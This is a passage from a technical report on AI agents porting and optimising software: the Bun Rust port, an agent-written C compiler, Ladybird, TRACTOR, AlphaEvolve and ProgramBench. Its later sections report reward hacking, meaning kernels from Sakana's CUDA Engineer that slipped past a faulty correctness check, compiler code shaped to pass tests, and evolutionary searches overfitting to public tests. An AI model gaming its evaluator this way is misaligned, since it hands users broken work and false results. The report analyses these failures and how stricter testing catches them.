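The merged change added 1,009,272 lines at a cost of about 16 cents each. Most of that money paid for checking and repair. The agents generated 690 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), or about 680 per added line, whereas a line of code is very roughly ten tokens long.

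Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the port by hand. At $250,000 per engineer, that would have cost about $1.40 a line, so the agents cost perhaps a quarter or a fifth as much. The time saved mattered more, because Bun could not have gone a year without fixes. The $165,000 cost of the agents excludes Sumner's own work, the servers, and everything after the merge, including the 11 rounds of security review done by the time Sumner wrote about the project in July.

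According to The Pragmatic Engineer, other teams could repeat the process if they have an engineer who knows the program very well and an extremely thorough test suite, and are willing to spend money without knowing how well it will work. Many old programs don't have such a test suite.

### Two of the 19 regressions

Most of the known regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does different things. The clearest case involves an *assertion* in the program itself, a line that stops the program if something that should always be true turns out to be false. In simplified form, the old code and its translation were:

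```
// Zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check that it landed in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the code inside the brackets. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, which programmers use for testing. In the release build that users get, the compiler removes the whole line, including the call that adds the file. As a result, Bun's development server, which updates a web page as its author edits the code, failed in some projects that used the React framework, though debug builds worked. The safe way is to call the function and store its result on one line, then assert something about the result on the next.

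Another regression was a piece of unfinished work. Bun keeps long file names in a list that grows in blocks, and the Zig code calculated how big each block should be. The agent that translated it put in a temporary number:

```
// stand-in until a later phase supplies the real value
const OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

The real value was 2,048. With 64, the list could hold 270,272 names instead of 8.4 million. No test needed more than that, but some users' projects did. When the list filled up, the program also tried to write one place past its end, a bug the agents had copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the released Zig version did not check for this and would have overwritten whatever came next in memory. Rust does check, so it stopped the program instead. This was a new crash for users, though probably better than silently corrupted memory.

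A reviewer could have caught either fault by reading the code closely. Catching the first requires knowing how the two languages treat assertions. The second was in code with a comment that the number was wrong.

### Can a suite that missed the old bugs check the new code?

The best technical criticism of the port comes from Kelley (2026), the head of the Zig project, in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. Kelley points out that Sumner justified the rewrite with a long list of bugs in the Zig version that the test suite had missed. He questions why anyone should trust the same suite to find the bugs in a million lines of new code that no person had fully read.

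Sumner's own figures give this some support. By July, the developers had fixed 128 bugs that could be reproduced in the last Zig release. The suite had passed with all of those bugs present, and also with the 19 regressions.

But a list of old bugs can't show how good a test suite is, because every bug that reaches a release is one the tests missed, whether they catch half of all mistakes or 99% of them. When the Rust version first ran on the integration servers, 972 test files failed, so the suite was clearly finding many translation mistakes.

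The suite also had less to show than Kelley's argument implies. It only had to show that the port had not made Bun worse, not that Bun was free of bugs. In a close translation, code that no test reaches will usually do what the old code did, because it has the same structure. The assertion bug is an exception, because the new code looked like the old code but behaved differently. Many of the old bugs were memory errors in rarely used code, which tests seldom trigger. Rust's compiler checks for several kinds of these errors without running the code, though only outside the `unsafe` parts.

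On balance, Kelley is right that a passing suite was not enough to show the port was safe to release, and Sumner did not release it when it was merged. The old bugs are weaker evidence that the suite was bad at catching translation mistakes. Mutation testing with typical translation mistakes could have measured how many the suite catches, but Sumner reports no such experiment.

Kelley also argues that Rust gets credit for improvements that Zig could have delivered. Sumner attributes a 2% to 5% speed gain to optimising the whole program when its parts are joined, which Zig has long supported. Bun's Linux program file shrank from 88 to 70 megabytes, but the initial port accounted for only 6.8 megabytes of that reduction, and Sumner attributes most of the 6.8 to overuse of one Zig feature. Kelley adds that the Zig compiler, which is about as long as Bun was before the port, builds from scratch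 in 16 seconds, and he asks for the equivalent figure for Bun in Rust, which Sumner's post doesn't include. These points weaken the argument that the port was necessary, but they don't show that it went badly.

### A C compiler written from nothing

Three months before the Bun port, a team of agents at Anthropic built a large program without an original to translate. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler is about 100,000 lines long, can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

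The agents had no coordinator. Each worked in its own copy of the project and claimed a job by adding a text file with the job's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, git rejected the second claim and that agent chose another job. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the others' and a new session began. Some agents had standing duties, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

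Running agents in parallel worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It stopped working when they had to compile Linux, which is in effect one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it in their own ways and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and switching some of them back to GCC narrowed it down. Like Bun's list of compiler errors, this divided one big failure into separate bugs that different agents could work on.

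The compiler relied on GCC for part of Linux's start-up code, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produced were slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke existing ones, and Carlini only partly solved this problem. Opus 4.6 is now several models old, so these shortcomings are better evidence of what agents could do in early 2026 than of what they can do today.

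Lattner, who created LLVM, the basis of many modern compilers, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner called it a "competent textbook implementation", something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. But several design choices seemed meant to pass the tests rather than handle C in general, and Lattner expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite. The bug reports seemed to confirm this.

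Bun's agents were less likely to make that mistake because, when a test failed, they could open the Zig file and see how the original handled the whole range of inputs, including those the tests never tried. The compiler's agents could run GCC but had no original source code to follow. They had to work out the general rule themselves, and it was often easier to write a special case that satisfied the test.

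### Ladybird's smaller, closely directed port

In February 2026, Kling, the founder of the web browser Ladybird, used Claude Code and Codex to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust (Kling, 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*). He made most of the decisions, including what to port, in what order and how the Rust should look, and gave the agents hundreds of small prompts. Several different models then reviewed the code. The port took about two weeks and produced 25,000 lines, or roughly 1,800 a day, compared with about 92,000 a day for the Bun agents.

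Kling could also use a much stricter test. The ported part turns JavaScript into bytecode, compact instructions that the rest of the engine runs. The same JavaScript should always produce the same bytecode, so Kling required the Rust version's bytecode to match the C++ version's byte for byte. It matched on all 52,898 tests in test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every script the pages loaded.

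To match the C++ version exactly, the Rust code had to copy even the way the C++ assigned temporary storage, and Kling admits that the result doesn't read like natural Rust. The project kept the C++ version during the changeover, but Ladybird (2026) reports that the Rust version is now on by default.

The side-by-side run covers inputs that no test author chose, so it answers much of Kelley's objection. It would have been harder to use on Bun as a whole, because Bun opens network connections, writes files and depends on timing, so doing everything twice would not reliably give identical results. However, some parts of Bun, such as the code that reads JavaScript or configuration files, behave like Ladybird's parser. The old and new versions of those parts could have been compared on millions of real files, but Sumner does not mention such a comparison.

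### The case for moving old C code to Rust

The security argument for ports like these applies much more to C and C++ than to Zig. Operating systems, browsers and network equipment all depend on old C code, and C does not stop a program from reading or writing memory that it shouldn't. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems to such memory errors. Google has been moving sensitive parts of Android to Rust for years, and IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) reports that the share of Android's vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76% to 24% in six years.

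At DARPA, the US military's research agency, Wallach manages TRACTOR, a programme to translate C to Rust automatically. Six teams began work in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their results. c2rust can already convert C to Rust by fixed rules, but its output is mostly `unsafe` code that is as dangerous as the original and harder to read. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, the programme aims for the quality and style that a skilled Rust programmer would produce.

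Wallach argues that translating the code is easier than showing that the new version is equivalent. Old programs often have few tests, and it is not always clear what "equivalent" should mean. One of Wallach's examples is a short C program that checks a password. It copies the user's input into an eight-byte buffer, and a longer input overflows into the variable that records whether the password was correct. A faithful translation would still let an intruder in. The tests for TRACTOR avoid this problem by checking only behaviour that the C language defines, which excludes such overflows.

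*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's method, which gives the language model far less freedom than Bun's agents had. Ordinary software works out which functions and data structures depend on which, and gives them to the model one at a time, starting with those that depend on nothing else. A line at the top of each file makes the compiler reject any `unsafe` code. Small adapters connect each translated piece to the remaining C, so the half-translated program can run the old tests after every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 75 of 80 C projects, each 150 to 3,000 lines long, into Rust that passed every test. A year earlier, the best model on *CRUST-Bench*, a different set of C-to-Rust tasks, solved 37% of the tasks even with the chance to repair its errors.

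The team also tried a much larger program, the command-line tool of libgit2, which handles git repositories. They deliberately left out the tests to see how much work it would take to repair the result. The agents turned 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no `unsafe` code, and it compiled. Its help command worked, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. One cause was that the code compared two items' addresses instead of their contents. The compiler accepted this because both comparisons are memory-safe. The agents had also left several functions as stubs. A developer working with an agent fixed these problems in eight hours, for $6.50 in model costs, and the command's output then matched the original's exactly on a large repository. The developer checked only that command and a benchmark script, so other faults may remain.

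*The Great Refactor* proposes to do this on a national scale. IFP, a US think tank, wants a non-profit organisation to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code by 2030, for about $100 million. It would start with libraries that many programs rely on, that have few people to maintain them, and that have enough tests to check a translation. Here is how its budget compares with the other figures:

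| Work | Cost | Lines | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by hand, an industry estimate that Wallach cites | $1 trillion | 1 billion | $1,000 |
| Great Refactor, proposed budget | $100 million | 100 million | $1 |
| Bun, model costs | $165,000 | 535,496 | 31 cents |
| C compiler, model costs | $20,000 | 100,000 | 20 cents |
| libgit2 tool before repairs, model costs | $2,530 | 112,000 | 2 cents |

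The first two rows include people's time, so the figures don't all measure the same thing. The $1,000 looks far too high for ordinary software, since Sumner's estimate for porting Bun by hand works out at less than $2 a line. The Great Refactor's $1 seems more realistic, but IFP expects about 70% of it to be spent on staff, and Bun's model costs alone would use up the remaining 30 cents or so. The proposal is therefore affordable only if most libraries are cheaper to translate than Bun, or if models become cheaper, which they may well do.

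The expected benefit is less certain. IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion, assuming that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit one in 200, and that each successful attack costs $4.8 million. On those figures, an average vulnerability costs $27,000, so the 100 million lines would need to contain about 74,000 memory flaws that somebody would otherwise have found, or one for every 1,350 lines. That seems a lot for mature libraries, but one very bad attack could cost more than the entire estimated savings. IFP acknowledges that attackers would turn to other weaknesses, that many organisations are slow to install updates, and that maintainers who don't know Rust may not want the new code.

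### What Bun's 13,000 "unsafe" keywords mean

By the standard of these projects, Bun's port is only partly finished. When Sumner wrote about it in July, the Rust code contained about 13,000 uses of the keyword `unsafe`, covering some 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5%. An `unsafe` block allows operations that the compiler can't check, such as following an address supplied by a C library.

The other 96.5% is not necessarily safe, because a fault in an `unsafe` block can cause a crash in code that contains no `unsafe`. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a bug report with an example from the port. A type that Bun used for file paths stored the address of some text. If a program freed the text and then read the path, an `unsafe` block inside the type would return the old address as though it were still valid. The compiler would normally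 have prevented this, but the block did not specify that the path depended on the text.

Even so, the `unsafe` keywords narrow down where reviewers need to look for memory errors. A memory error in the Rust version has to involve an `unsafe` block or the C and C++ code that Bun still uses, whereas in Zig any line that handled an address might be at fault, and no search could list the dangerous ones. Sumner says that 78% of the blocks are a single line, usually a call to a C library or an address that came from C++. An AI-generated audit that Bun (2026) published a week after the merge counted 13,365 blocks and concluded that most could be removed. Many were there only because the agents had copied the structure of the Zig code closely.

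Removing those blocks means redesigning parts of the program, which the mechanical port had deliberately put off. It also makes the Rust less like the Zig, so reviewers can no longer check the two side by side. Some `unsafe` code will remain in any case. About a fifth of Bun was C++ before the port, and it still includes large C and C++ libraries for running JavaScript, encrypting connections and storing data. A memory flaw in one of those libraries is as dangerous as it was before the port.

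## Searching for better code by variation and selection

An evolutionary search can find faster code by trying many variants. Nobody knows in advance what the faster code looks like, so it doesn't help to copy the structure of the old code as closely as possible, as the agents that ported Bun did.

### The search as an algorithm

The user starts by marking the code that the search may change. In AlphaEvolve, this takes two comments:

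```
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def sort_rows(rows, column):
    return merge_sort(rows, column)
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def evaluate():
    ...   # runs sort_rows on test tables and returns its scores
```

Everything outside the markers stays fixed, including the evaluator. The code inside has to run, but Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, note that it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The search then repeats the loop described earlier, which in simplified form is:

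```
put the starting program and its score in the database
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, others = pick programs, favouring high scores
    prompt = instructions + others + parent, with their scores
    edit   = model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)        # marked code only
    if child fails the quick tests: discard it
    else if child fails the full tests: discard it
    else: measure child and add it, with its score, to the database
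return the best program in the database
```

The user can add equations or research papers to the prompt. The model outputs a list of replacements, each of which contains a passage from the parent program and the new text for it. For very short programs, the model can rewrite the whole block. AlphaEvolve originally used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

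Testing in stages saves computing time, which matters because AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. For example, the evaluator might first test a sorting function on ten short lists, then try a thousand long ones only if it sorts those correctly. The evaluator can also return several scores, such as speed and memory use. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improved results on the main one, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples.

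### How the database keeps variety

If the search always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, the database would soon fill with near copies of one program. This is a problem because a better design often scores lower at first. For example, a first attempt at radix sort, which sorts numbers digit by digit, might run more slowly than a well-tuned merge sort, and the search would drop it before any edit could improve it.

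FunSearch, the 2023 Google DeepMind system from which AlphaEvolve descends, divides its programs into separate populations called *islands*. Each prompt uses programs from one island, and the resulting program goes back to the same island. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island, so a population stuck on a poor idea is eventually replaced (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

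Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that get the same score on every test input. It picks a group first and then a program from that group, favouring shorter ones. Five hundred trivial rewordings of one program therefore compete as a single group. The chance of picking group i, which has score sᵢ, is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T), where T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here n is the number of programs on the island, and T₀ and N are settings. T, the *temperature*, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups have scores of 10 and 11, the search picks the better group 73% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.25. T falls as the island gains programs and returns to T₀ after every N programs, so the search alternates between trying many ideas and concentrating on the best.

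AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites, though its paper gives few details. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by their features and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and complexity as examples. With these features, a short, simple program can survive without outscoring a long, complicated one.

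### FunSearch

The best-known result from FunSearch concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no larger one exists. With eight digits there are 6,561 possible lists, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch contained 496.

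FunSearch evolved a program that builds the set. The researchers wrote a fixed outline that adds lists in order of priority and skips any list that would break the rule. The search could change only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gave every list a priority of zero. It found a cap set of 512, but in only 4 of 140 runs. Because the outline enforced the rule, every set the program built was valid, though a strange priority function could make the set small.

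Another experiment applied FunSearch to *online bin packing*, a problem closer to ordinary software. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to choose a bin for each before the next arrives. A common rule, best fit, picks the fullest bin that still has room. On one set of tests with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the rule that FunSearch found used 0.03% more. Romera-Paredes and colleagues could see from the code that the new rule did better because it uses the fullest bin only when the item almost fills it, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fit.

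### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop on a larger scale:

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One Python function, 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines, any language |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Model samples per problem | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores it can optimise | One | Several |

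AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. It works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49.

Saving one multiplication matters because the entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so the method can be used at several levels. For matrices with 1,024 rows, it applies at five levels and needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method (48⁵ against 49⁵), although extra additions could offset some of that gain. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications either worked only in special kinds of arithmetic or could not be used at several levels.

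AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods by adjusting numbers a little at a time. Over 15 successive edits, it changed how that program chose its starting values, added random noise, and penalised values that were not multiples of 0.5. The evaluator rounded each value to a multiple of 0.5 before checking the result, so that rounding errors could not make a wrong method look right. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes in all. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on over 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

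### Scheduling Google's jobs and training Gemini

Borg, the software that runs Google's data centres, has to decide which machine gets each new job. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs even if half its processor capacity is free, so that capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved the formula that Borg uses to rank machines. If a job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's priority is

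−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its free processor capacity and half of its free memory, and about −10 if the job would take 90% of its free processor capacity and 10% of its free memory. Borg therefore tends to choose machines where the job would take similar shares of both, so that neither runs out much before the other.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google deployed the formula across its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

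AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Training relies on *kernels*, small programs written for a particular kind of chip. One of them multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the size in days, while engineers had needed months for such work. It timed each candidate on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes that Google had collected from the kernel's users, and the team kept the other half to test the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time.

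In both cases, the search could safely try odd ideas because a bad one could only waste time. Borg ranks only machines it has already found can run the job, and the tile size does not change what the kernel calculates. In a third project, however, any edit could have changed the results, because AlphaEvolve was editing the compiled code for FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models depend on. The system compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version, which ran 32% faster, was correct for every possible input.

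A better Gemini should also make AlphaEvolve better, so this is a feedback loop, but so far a weak one. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that each round took months. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, creates a more direct loop by using this kind of search on a coding agent's own code.

### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, lists many more uses. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88% of power-grid problems, up from 14%. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, it reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

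These are a company's figures for its own product, and the report describes no failures and gives few details of the comparisons. The figures show that the method works on a wide range of problems, but not how often it works. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced in July 2026 that all Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve, after a private trial that began in December 2025.

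Several other systems are open source, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve (from the Japanese company Sakana AI) and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, and beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 when all three had the same budget.

### How much of the machinery is necessary?

AlphaEvolve's developers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, the model always edited the original program instead of evolved ones. Other versions left out the background information in the prompt, used only a small model, or let the search change just one function. The developers tested all of these versions on matrix multiplication and two of them on the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Every version did noticeably worse than the full system.

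Those tests compare AlphaEvolve with weaker versions of itself. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) instead compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The simplest, repeated sampling, asks the model for a fresh solution many times and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so luck may have affected some results.

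Restating the problem helped far more than changing the search method. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods they were testing reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. On the problem of packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

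*Hill sampling* is a compromise between repeated sampling and a full evolutionary search. It keeps only the best program so far and asks the model for many edits of it, 512 per round in the largest version. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tried it with small open models:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Hill sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635863 | 2.635983 |
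| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380923 | 0.380898 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 |

The circle-packing result took 14 rounds and less than five hours on eight graphics chips. Hill sampling also did better than repeated sampling on that problem, so building on the best program helped. Islands and a large database weren't needed. However, the top circle-packing results now differ only in the fifth or sixth digit, so the problem is no longer a good way to compare search methods.

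The methods differ more on the kissing number problem. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so the comparison isn't fair. But this is also one of the two problems on which AlphaEvolve did worse with evolution switched off. Evolution seems worthwhile when a good solution takes a long series of improvements, and much less so when a strong model can write one in a single attempt.

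In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems and found a lot of wasted effort. Each run had 100 steps, but the final program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one. About 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit changed only numerical settings, which other methods can do with less computation.

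A better way to propose edits might reduce this waste. AVO, the NVIDIA system in which a coding agent tests and repairs each edit before submitting it, spent seven days optimizing attention kernels for NVIDIA chips. According to the University of Virginia course notes, it explored over 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. The best was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's standard library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, though experts had spent months tuning both.

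### A faster program that fails on odd lengths

All of these methods depend on the evaluator. Suppose a function takes 10 milliseconds and the search is looking for a faster version. The evaluator gives zero to any program that fails a test, and otherwise divides 10 by the program's time in milliseconds. The search comes up with two variants:

| Program | Time | Behaviour | Score if every test has even length |
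|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 ms | Correct | 1.0 |
| Variant A | 8 ms | Correct | 1.25 |
| Variant B | 4 ms | Fails on inputs of odd length | 2.5 |

Variant B might process items in pairs and ignore any item left over. If no test input has an odd length, B looks twice as good as A. Using FunSearch's formula with T = 0.25, the search would pick B as the next parent 99% of the time. Most later programs would inherit the fault, and the user would receive a fast program that drops the last item of every odd-length input.

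With a single odd-length test, B would score zero and the search would discard it, then pick A 73% of the time and the original otherwise. Random lengths would also work, because the chance that 20 of them are all even is about one in a million.

A longer search is more likely to produce an edit that exploits a gap in the tests. If one edit in a thousand does this, a run of 5,000 edits has a 99% chance of producing at least one.

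Testing the winner on fresh inputs, as Google did with its scheduling formula, catches some of these faults. Pelleriti and colleagues did this for programming contest problems, which have public tests for contestants and private ones for the final ranking. Two of the four systems *overfitted* on at least 30% of the problems checked, meaning their gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

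### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used an evolutionary search to write kernels for NVIDIA's graphics chips. The company reported that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. Import AI (2025) reports that within days, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they did not do the required work. The search had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

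*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes one way this kind of exploit can work. KernelBench is the set of tasks that Sakana AI used. An evaluator runs the original code, which leaves the correct answer in memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the output, possibly from the same memory. If so, a kernel that does nothing passes the check in almost no time, because the correct answer is still there.

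Some of the tasks were also faulty. In some, the output barely changed from one input to another, so a kernel could ignore part of the calculation and still be close enough to pass. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Sakana AI, reports that an improved version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when the faulty tasks were left out. The paper also reports kernels with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

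The team then wrote stricter tests, which run each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, measure the time in more than one way, and cover the calculations for training a model as well as for using it. They also had language models look for errors in each kernel before the tests. The models' judgements were right only 73% to 82% of the time, which is good enough to avoid wasting time on bad kernels but not to replace the tests. Under the stricter tests, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

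Sakana AI had published about 30,000 of the original kernels, and other researchers can still use them if they check them first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the code of the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 tasks, moving on to the next fastest if that kernel cheated or merely called PyTorch.

The original results should have raised suspicion anyway, because PyTorch's common operations already use carefully tuned code. A hundredfold speedup more likely means that a program skipped the work than that it did it better. A simple precaution is to have someone read the code of any candidate whose score seems too good.

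### Which problems suit the method

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch needs a fast evaluator, a score that shows small improvements, and a small piece of code that can change while the rest stays fixed. Speed is a good score because a program that is 1% faster scores slightly higher. A pass-or-fail score gives the search nothing to build on until a program passes. For that reason, they excluded mathematical proofs in 2023. Models have since improved so much that both AlphaEvolve and a very simple alternative have proved open theorems, as Gideoni and colleagues note.

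The search still needs an automatic evaluator. It can't improve how tidy a program looks to the user unless someone can turn tidiness into a number, and it is too slow if each score requires a laboratory experiment. Writing the evaluator can also be the hardest part of the job. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent months discovering constraints they had not thought to specify, because the system kept finding invalid solutions.

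Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises starting a rewrite from code that already works and only needs to run better. Searching by variation and selection is therefore a poor way to port a program like Bun, where an agent can read each compiler error and fix it, with little reason to generate many variants. But most programs spend much of their time in a few small functions. Once a port works, those functions are good candidates for a search that checks each variant's output against the slower version's.

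## How often agents succeed at rebuilding whole programs

The Bun port and the C compiler are single projects, and their developers might not have written about them if they had failed. To find out how often agents succeed, researchers use *benchmarks*, which give every agent the same tasks and score the results the same way. Results from late 2026 suggest that the best agents, working alone, can usually build a small program correctly from a clear specification. When they have to work out a program's behaviour by running it, they more often produce one that passes nearly all, but not all, of the tests.

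### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. The agent has to write new source code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. It has no internet access and never sees the tests.

All 200 programs come from open-source projects, and most are written in Rust, Go, C or C++. They range from 212 lines to 2.7 million, with a median of about 8,600. They include small command-line tools but also SQLite (a database), FFmpeg (which converts audio and video) and the interpreter for the PHP language.

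Another agent, which could read the original code, wrote most of the 248,853 hidden tests. It started with tests that ran the program and checked the output, measured which lines of code they reached, and added tests for the lines they missed. One test for a compression tool, for example, compresses random data, changes one byte of the compressed data and checks that the tool detects the damage. A separate checker flagged weak tests, such as those that only confirmed that the program had finished without an error. The researchers then removed every test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass.

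On a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. The share of tests that a dummy program passes is a better sign of whether they detect mistakes. It was 18.5% without the checker and 3.7% with it.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues report two scores. A program is *fully resolved* if the agent's version passes every test, and *almost resolved* if it passes at least 95% of them. In May 2026, they tested nine models:

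| Model | Fully resolved | Almost resolved | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | $0.33 |

The other four models also scored zero on both measures.

Each agent had up to six hours, but in 98% of runs it treated the task as finished before time ran out. GPT-5.4 typically ran 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one go. The zeros therefore reflect partly how soon these models stopped and partly what they could do.

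The first full success came within about a week. Lieret (2026) announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had fully resolved one program at each of two effort settings, writing it in C at one and in Python at the other. Scores then rose quickly. Unofficial copies of the leaderboard from the autumn show top scores of about 19% fully resolved and 70% almost resolved, or roughly 38 and 140 of the 200 programs. Because these figures are second-hand, the exact scores are less certain than the approximate size of the rise.

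Model names on the leaderboard can also be misleading. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 for safety reasons, and a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the rate of these handoffs at 100% for ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score listed under Fable 5 from that summer may therefore belong to Opus 4.8.

### Why so few programs pass every test

ProgramBench has an average of 1,244 tests per program. Suppose an agent's version has a 99.9% chance of passing each one, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all of them is

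0.999^1,244 ≈ 0.29

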